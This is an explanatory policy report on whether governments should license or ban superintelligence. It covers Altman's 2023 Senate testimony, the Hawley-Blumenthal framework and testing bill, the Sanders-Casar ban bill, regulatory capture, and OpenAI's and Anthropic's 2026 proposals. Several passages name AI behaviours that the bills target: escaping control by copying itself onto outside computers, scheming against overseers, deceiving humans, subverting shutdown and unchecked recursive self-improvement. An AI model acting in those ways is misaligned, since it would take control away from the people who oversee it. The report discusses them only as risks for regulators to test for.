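# OpenAI and other AI lab leaders on licensing superintelligence instead of banning it

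## What a license and a ban would each do

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than people in most domains. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build it, and since 2023 politicians, scientists and the companies' executives have argued over how governments should respond. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to build or release a system, and an authority could refuse or withdraw that permission. The leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for licensing in May 2023, along with an international inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A ban would make it illegal to build such systems, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. A public statement called for a ban in October 2025, and two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to enact one in September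 2026.

### Superintelligence and frontier models

The definition of "far more capable" determines which systems a law would cover. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a ban, came with a note describing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill from early September 2026, sets a much lower threshold, describing systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A system that did many kinds of office work about as well as a competent professional could meet the summary's definition while falling far short of the statement's.

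A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most licensing proposals start with frontier models because, unlike superintelligence, they already exist. A frontier model of 2023 is ordinary today, though, and lawmakers want a steadier definition. They often use a threshold of computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows that number before training begins, when the model's abilities are still uncertain. But developers keep learning to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

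### Five controls, from weakest to strongest

Registration is the mildest option. A car owner tells the state who owns the car and gets a plate. The clerk can reject the form if the fee is missing, but not because the car is too fast. Under AI registration, a developer would have to tell an authority that a model exists, and perhaps its size and purpose, but this would not give the authority power to refuse the model.

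The next option is mandatory evaluation without a veto. The US road safety agency, for example, buys new cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes star ratings that must appear on the window sticker, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold. The nearest American proposal for AI is a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a compulsory testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket's summary. Testers would look for signs that a model could escape control, help to make weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or scheme against its overseers.

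Such a program mainly produces information, but that information could lead to much stronger government control. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped, notes in its approving review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, that the options include nationalization.

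Licensing adds the power to refuse permission. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can reject a design, attach conditions, order a shutdown or revoke the license years later. For AI, much depends on when a developer needs the license. A license required only for public release doesn't cover a model that a company trains and keeps for its own staff. If developers need one before training, the regulator has to judge a system that doesn't exist yet.

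A conditional ban forbids an activity until a set condition is met. In 1976, for example, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their high-level waste. More than four decades later, that condition was still unmet.

The strongest control is a permanent ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no end date. It forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and it required them to destroy their existing stocks. It also needs much ordinary regulation, because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Members may keep small quantities of the worst agents for research and protection, and inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. Even a permanent ban can be reversed. A state can leave the convention on 90 days' notice, and Congress can repeal any ban it passes.

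### What the IAEA does

The IAEA comes up often in this debate. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, license reactors. The agency carries out its checks under safeguards agreements with states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and must sign such an agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have no such duty and open to inspection only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

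A state with a full agreement declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration by counting and weighing material, sealing containers, leaving cameras running between visits and taking swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. If they find a discrepancy the state can't explain, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the agency's Board of Governors. The board can demand a remedy, suspend technical help and refer the state to the UN Security Council.

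The agency's own power ends there. It has no police and cannot enter a country that shuts it out. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. In North Korea, for example, inspectors found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency could not compel an answer, and its board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the agency found the discrepancy.

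The nuclear system as a whole also combines licensing with a ban. Most of its members may run power reactors, licensed by their own regulators, but may not build bombs. Inspectors check that nuclear power programs aren't used to make weapons.

### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organized the best-known call for a ban. Its one-sentence text asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably," and there must be "strong public buy-in." Because both conditions must hold, a technical solution that most voters rejected would not be enough.

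Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the early signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

The sentence works as a statement of principle, but it would need almost everything added to become a law. It has no threshold, enforcing agency or penalty, and it doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus had been reached or how anyone would measure buy-in.

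### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act supplies many of those missing details. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

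The permanent part of the bill forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two alternative definitions in the bill as introduced: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general abilities. The first is narrower than the sponsors' earlier summary, which said "match or exceed" and so included systems that only equal human performance. The summary also went further by including systems that someone could easily modify to meet the definition.

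The bill also covers systems that precede superintelligence, since a ban on finished superintelligence alone might come too late to matter. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary that quotes the text, a system with even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even for a company's internal use. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.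 The sponsors' first announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included subverting shutdown commands among the forbidden abilities.

These traits probably matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because some of them describe models that already exist. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading labs sell now, which is hard to dispute given the quoted wording. It is less clear how far the ban would reach beyond those models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was contributing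 to the research. A court would have to decide whether doubling the rate of improvement counts as "greatly."

Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. When asked how that would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

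Besides its permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal one. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice the bill's threshold, so the pause would cover far more than the current frontier. It would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

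From then on, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. In this report's terms, that is a fairly strict license. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. It would work with the State Department toward agreements with other countries to ban superintelligence everywhere.

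Individuals who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty." The criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an executive who ignored a serious risk that a model had a forbidden trait could be guilty even if they didn't intend the model to have it.

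### Where a license and a ban meet

The leading American bill to ban superintelligence also contains a licensing system. The two approaches overlap because a license that nobody can qualify for is in effect a ban. For example, a law might license superintelligence only if the developer could prove that the system would never resist shutdown. If nobody could prove that, the authority would refuse every applicant. California's reactor law worked much like this for decades.

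The prohibition in the 2025 statement also resembles a license, with two requirements that nobody has yet met. According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defends the prohibition with an argument that a supporter of strict licensing could fully accept. He compares it to the rules for drugs, aircraft and reactors, whose makers must satisfy independent experts before they may sell anything.

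The main remaining difference is the default. A licensing law creates an office that routinely considers applications, and an applicant who fails can fix the problem, try again or appeal, while a ban leaves nothing to apply for. The default also determines who gains from delay. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill lasts until the new department is fully staffed, so a Congress that underfunded the department would prolong the pause. Underfunding a testing program that had no veto would instead help the developers.

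A license and a ban also differ in who bears the burden of proof, though the difference is less clear-cut. Drug makers must show that a product is safe and effective. But a law can require advance clearance and still put the burden on the regulator. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, for example, a company could start making a new substance after 90 days unless the government acted to stop it. A license for AI could follow either pattern. The 2025 statement goes further than the drug rules because it requires agreement from scientists at large and from the public, which no single company could secure with good evidence about its own model. Under a permanent ban, no evidence is enough by itself, because someone would still have to persuade the legislature to repeal the law.

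Penalties are the least reliable way to tell a license from a ban, because licensing laws can carry prison terms too. Regulators mostly fine companies or suspend their licenses, while the Sanders-Casar bill includes prison terms and also covers people who only possess or fund a forbidden system. But running a nuclear reactor without a license is a federal crime in the United States, with up to ten years in prison for a willful violation. Licensing does provide one tool that a ban lacks. The regulator can withdraw a license that a company wants to keep, without first winning a criminal trial.

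## The 2023 proposals for licensing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for licensing at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Six days later, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority for superintelligence, and in September the two senators published their own licensing framework. All three proposals would put the most capable models under an official body, but they differ on which models it would cover and whether it could refuse one.

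### Altman's testimony

Altman's written request was milder than what he went on to say aloud. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) advised the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. This wording left room for registration alone, which would not let an authority refuse a model. Altman also wanted a wide range of experts to keep the safety standards up to date, and asked policymakers to think about how licensing could work worldwide.

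At the hearing, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements," leaving out registration, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant. He proposed an agency that could issue and revoke AI licenses, and Altman agreed.

Altman described his proposal most fully when John Kennedy, another Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they had the power. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, enforce safety standards and revoke licenses. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether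 the model met the standards. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people.

This was a request for full licensing, since a model that failed the tests could not go on sale. But Altman meant it for future models. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said it was for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

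Senator Jon Ossoff pressed for a legal definition. Altman thought a threshold of computing power would be easiest to write, though regulators would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. A persuasion threshold fits badly with exempting existing models. Altman had told Hawley earlier that morning that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of OpenAI's greatest concerns, so the threshold might have covered GPT-4 unless regulators set it high.

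Altman offered these rules as an alternative to stopping. An open letter that March had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked whether its signatories were right. Altman said a fixed-length pause was the wrong way to frame the issue, because nobody knew what would happen when the six months ended. He said the important thing was for models to pass audits and safety standards before training. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

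The other two witnesses disagreed with each other about creating an agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the big AI companies, wanted a cabinet-level organization and, eventually, an international one. Under his proposal, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, a developer would have to show outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it to something like 100 million people, and the agency could recall it afterward. Unlike Altman, Marcus wanted the rules to cover products already in use, including AutoGPT, which gave a language model access to the internet and to source code.

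Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as credit or hiring decisions, under existing regulators. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for the technology itself, Montgomery answered "I don't think so," but allowed that some tools might need a license. Montgomery later conceded to Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency. Hirono saw a problem with regulating by use, because the same tool can write both jokes and material for election fraud.

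### An authority for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is about AI systems that did not exist yet, ones "dramatically more capable than even AGI." The three executives thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They put forward three ideas.

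One proposal was coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. The post gives no figure for that limit and no way to measure it. Like any capability threshold, the limit would be difficult to apply because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it.

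The second idea was "something like an IAEA," an international authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and how they secured them. These powers go well beyond the IAEA's own task of checking what states declare. But the post doesn't list a power to refuse a license or stop a training run, and it mentions licenses only as one of the burdens that smaller systems should be spared. The authority could in effect block a release by restricting deployment to zero, but the company might already have built the system.

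OpenAI hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would help with enforcement. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a large, steady supply of electricity, which are harder to hide than software. Altman had told the Senate that few companies make competitive chips and that this gives the United States leverage over other countries. The authority would come in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of its likely rules, and individual countries could then put them into law. OpenAI didn't specify in the post what would trigger each new stage, and nothing in the post obliges a company to begin.

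The third idea was research into making a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open question. If that research failed, an honest inspector under the second idea would have to reject every superintelligence, and the system would work as a ban. OpenAI doesn't discuss that outcome in the post, and closes by arguing that stopping superintelligence would itself be risky and difficult.

OpenAI wanted to exempt everything below "a significant capability threshold," including open-source projects. It judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. GPT-4, then its best product, would therefore have needed no license. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said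 it didn't yet know how to arrange this.

### The senators' framework

Blumenthal and Hawley began instead with products already on the market. Their framework, a short outline published by Senator Blumenthal's office, has five parts. The first covers licensing, and the second would let both the regulator and private plaintiffs hold companies liable for harm. The second part would also clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, doesn't cover AI. The third would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The last two cover transparency and protections for consumers and children, such as a right to human review of important decisions.

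The heading of the first part refers to a "licensing regime," but the text beneath it requires companies only to "register with an independent oversight body." This requirement would apply to developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The text then makes licenses conditional on developers maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit companies that sought a license, and its staff would be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules."

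The senators' framework could be read as requiring either a license or only registration. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, interprets it as requiring companies to apply for and receive a license. That is the better reading, because the conditions would mean little if no one could turn down a company that failed them. But the conditions concern the developer's procedures, not the model's behavior. A company with all four programs in place could apparently get a license for a model that did badly in its own tests. The proposal Altman described in his answer to Kennedy would have ruled this out. The senators' plan covered far more systems than OpenAI's but required less of each one.

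The framework was also vague about which models would need a license. The Center for AI Policy asked for specific criteria and for thresholds that the regulator would adjust as algorithms improved. It suggested a fast track for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for forecasting demand or detecting fraud. The group also quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which was by then OpenAI's largest backer. Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step."

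### From a license to a test

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. The AI bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced two years later, on September 29, 2025, was much narrower. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create the Department of Energy testing program described earlier and bar anyone from releasing a model above the computing threshold without taking part. Developers would have to give the department whatever it needs, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves).

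The bill doesn't say that a model has to pass, but it sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't say whether a company may release a model during testing. A hostile department might try to use these omissions to block a release, and a court would have to decide whether it could. Use inside the company doesn't count as deployment, but the duty to take part starts when a developer takes steps to begin a training run.

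Licensing remains as a task for the department, whose plan for permanent oversight must recommend "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The political setting had also changed. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the bill after a year in which Congress had debated whether to eliminate AI regulation altogether. A compulsory test was already ambitious in that setting.

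The bill has not left committee. Legisletter lists its latest action as the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections.

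Meanwhile, other senators were negotiating something closer to a license. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model it considered unsafe and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, as many companies want.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Senator Dick Durbin said at the 2023 hearing that he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep new competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

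Several prominent researchers made this charge against the AI labs. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Meta gave its models away at the time, so it had a stake too.

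People who wanted strict rules had also raised the worry at the hearing. According to Digital Watch, Marcus warned of a system that would not really make anything safer but would be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it." Hawley said the interests that agencies are supposed to watch usually end up controlling them, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal feared that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

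Licensing could favor established companies even if Altman proposed it in good faith. They can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in sales, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. If an agency takes a year to review each application, the market leader can keep selling its existing models, but a challenger has nothing to sell. Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for GPT-4, which its next model would presumably meet more easily than a rival's would.

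Evidence from another technology law suggests that such effects are real. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% within a week. The sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The GDPR isn't a licensing law, however, and the best reply for defenders of AI licensing is that the GDPR applied to small vendors as well as large ones.

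Altman told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source developers should be spared requirements they couldn't meet. Such an exemption answers the complaint about cost. The threshold in the 2025 bill works similarly, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and a company that can pay for one can also pay for an audit. The 2023 framework is weaker here because it has no explicit exemption for small or open-source developers, so a five-person company selling facial recognition would have had to register, just as Microsoft would.

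An exemption protects a serious challenger much less. A start-up loses the exemption when its model becomes good enough to compete with the leaders, which is also when the leaders have the most reason to want it delayed. Above the threshold, open-source developers would also be unable to comply with a recall order, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. A regulator that insisted on recall would therefore in effect forbid open release at the frontier, whatever the size of the developer.

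The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address a different route to capture, in which officials go easy on companies that may later hire them. The rules are worth having, but the field is small, and many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked at one of the labs or own shares in one. A strict rule would exclude some of the expertise that Blumenthal said the agency would need.

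The parts of the framework that don't depend on the agency being impartial are more promising. Private citizens could sue, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules. A captured regulator could do little to stop those lawsuits. Marcus objected to Hawley that litigation can take a decade, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Developers would also have to give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate models. The framework adds a public database of serious incidents, but the oversight body would set it up, so a captured one could neglect it. The 2025 bill lacks both the right to sue and the conflict-of-interest rules, but it gives its testers no clear veto, so they would have less power to keep a rival off the market.

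A high threshold answers most of the objection for small developers, but nothing in the three 2023 documents fully answers it for a startup that could become the next OpenAI. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's leaders wanted protection from competition. The company later opposed requiring government approval for new models, which is odd if it expected licensing to shield it from competitors, although by then it also had much more revenue to lose from a delayed release.

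## How the labs' positions changed in 2025 and 2026

On May 8, 2025, two years after asking senators for a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that government approval would be a mistake. The Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked a leading question about how much a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's would hurt the United States in the race to build AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous." He also said that some policy was good, though he had become more afraid of it going too far.

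Europe was a weaker example than Cruz suggested, because the EU's AI Act doesn't make developers get permission before they release a general-purpose model. They must notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, then assess and reduce its risks. The Commission can order a model off the market after its release.

By December 2026, OpenAI again wanted mandatory rules for frontier models, but not a licensing requirement. Anthropic had moved further and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release.

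### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, assigns model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Once it had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

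This is close to the crash-test system for cars, with an extra concession to the developer. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

OpenAI's reasons are partly practical. It warned that a new institution should take on duties only as it gained the people, money and legal powers to perform them, and it preferred several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper." An agency with a veto and too few testers could hold up every release for months, which is a reason to delay the veto rather than omit it. OpenAI didn't propose a veto for any stage, although it left room for CAISI to take on new responsibilities. It also wrote that no single company should decide the pace of AI, but under its plan each company would still decide when its own models were safe enough to sell.

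The blueprint proposes stricter oversight of models that a company keeps for its own staff. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check powerful internal models, the security around them and progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would report to CAISI, which could alert policymakers but could not halt the work.

In September OpenAI began to talk about stopping development as well as testing. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the world needed shared standards on "when development should slow or stop." He said nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until they could do it safely. He still offered the June blueprint, which lacked the veto, as the route to a federal law. But he expected OpenAI to support bills that would materially raise safety standards,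 even ones it would have designed differently. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had earlier declined to endorse. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

### A limit on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the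 future by building it.

In 2023 the same two men had suggested a cap on how fast frontier capability grew each year. The new limit is on the level of capability, so a lab that reached it would have to wait, no matter how slowly it got there. If this limit were law, it would be a conditional ban on everything above the current threshold, but OpenAI proposed an agreement among labs rather than a law. As Constantin points out, the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

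OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ," and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. A single number is convenient, and labs could compare their scores if they all tested on the same secret text.

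But perplexity is a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models, though those models were far worse than people at most other work. Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what a model gains from later training and from tools. OpenAI may have recognized part of this problem, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better test of control, but it is much harder to quantify.

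### Anthropic's aviation model

Until 2026 Anthropic asked governments mainly for transparency. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he thought a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic had seen the same thing happen with its own voluntary rules, under which trivial requirements could take up most of the compliance work. It therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

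Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had since removed any doubt about the danger. He now wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would be tested and audited like aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He added that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

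Anthropic (2026) turned this into a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator, with access to the company's best models and unredacted reports, would publish its own judgment.

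The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical review of OpenAI's blueprint, summarizes Anthropic's plan as one in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. That is the aim, but Anthropic was less definite about the means. It offered lawmakers a menu of options and suggested that they could begin with a lighter version. On this menu, an agency could act against four kinds of violation:

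- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models "as deployed," even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. An aviation regulator certifies a new airliner before it carries passengers, but most of the remedies Anthropic lists would take effect after a dangerous model was released, and the ban on deployment would apply to the next one. To get what Amodei described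 in the essay, a legislature would have to add a clearer power to stop the first release.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law matched the strongest measures in its own proposal, and only for the functions Congress had taken over.

In June and July 2026, the US government was already exercising a de facto power of approval over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which critics called improvised licensing. Without a statute, a company has no fixed standard to meet and no clear decision to appeal. Anthropic's proposal addresses both problems by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and allowing developers to ask a court for a fast review.

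### Amodei's speed limit

By September Amodei thought that testing finished models was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, which the labs now call pacing. He recommended outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators and has since begun working with them.

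*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's post and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable," but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

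Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait immediately, as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. Anthropic is also delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

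In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares the race toward superintelligence to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop the car but Amodei proposes to go slightly slower. He assumes for illustration that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The legal version would add at most 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, which is substantial, but a fixed wait expires whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem. If enforced, OpenAI's proposed thresholds would at least require proof of safeguards.

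### The international body

Leaders of the other large labs have proposed less. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a joint international research center for the last steps to AGI, an inspectorate like the IAEA, and some kind of technical United Nations above them. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would favor a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft both published essays on superintelligence in 2025, in which they promised to be careful about what their own companies would build but did not propose licensing.

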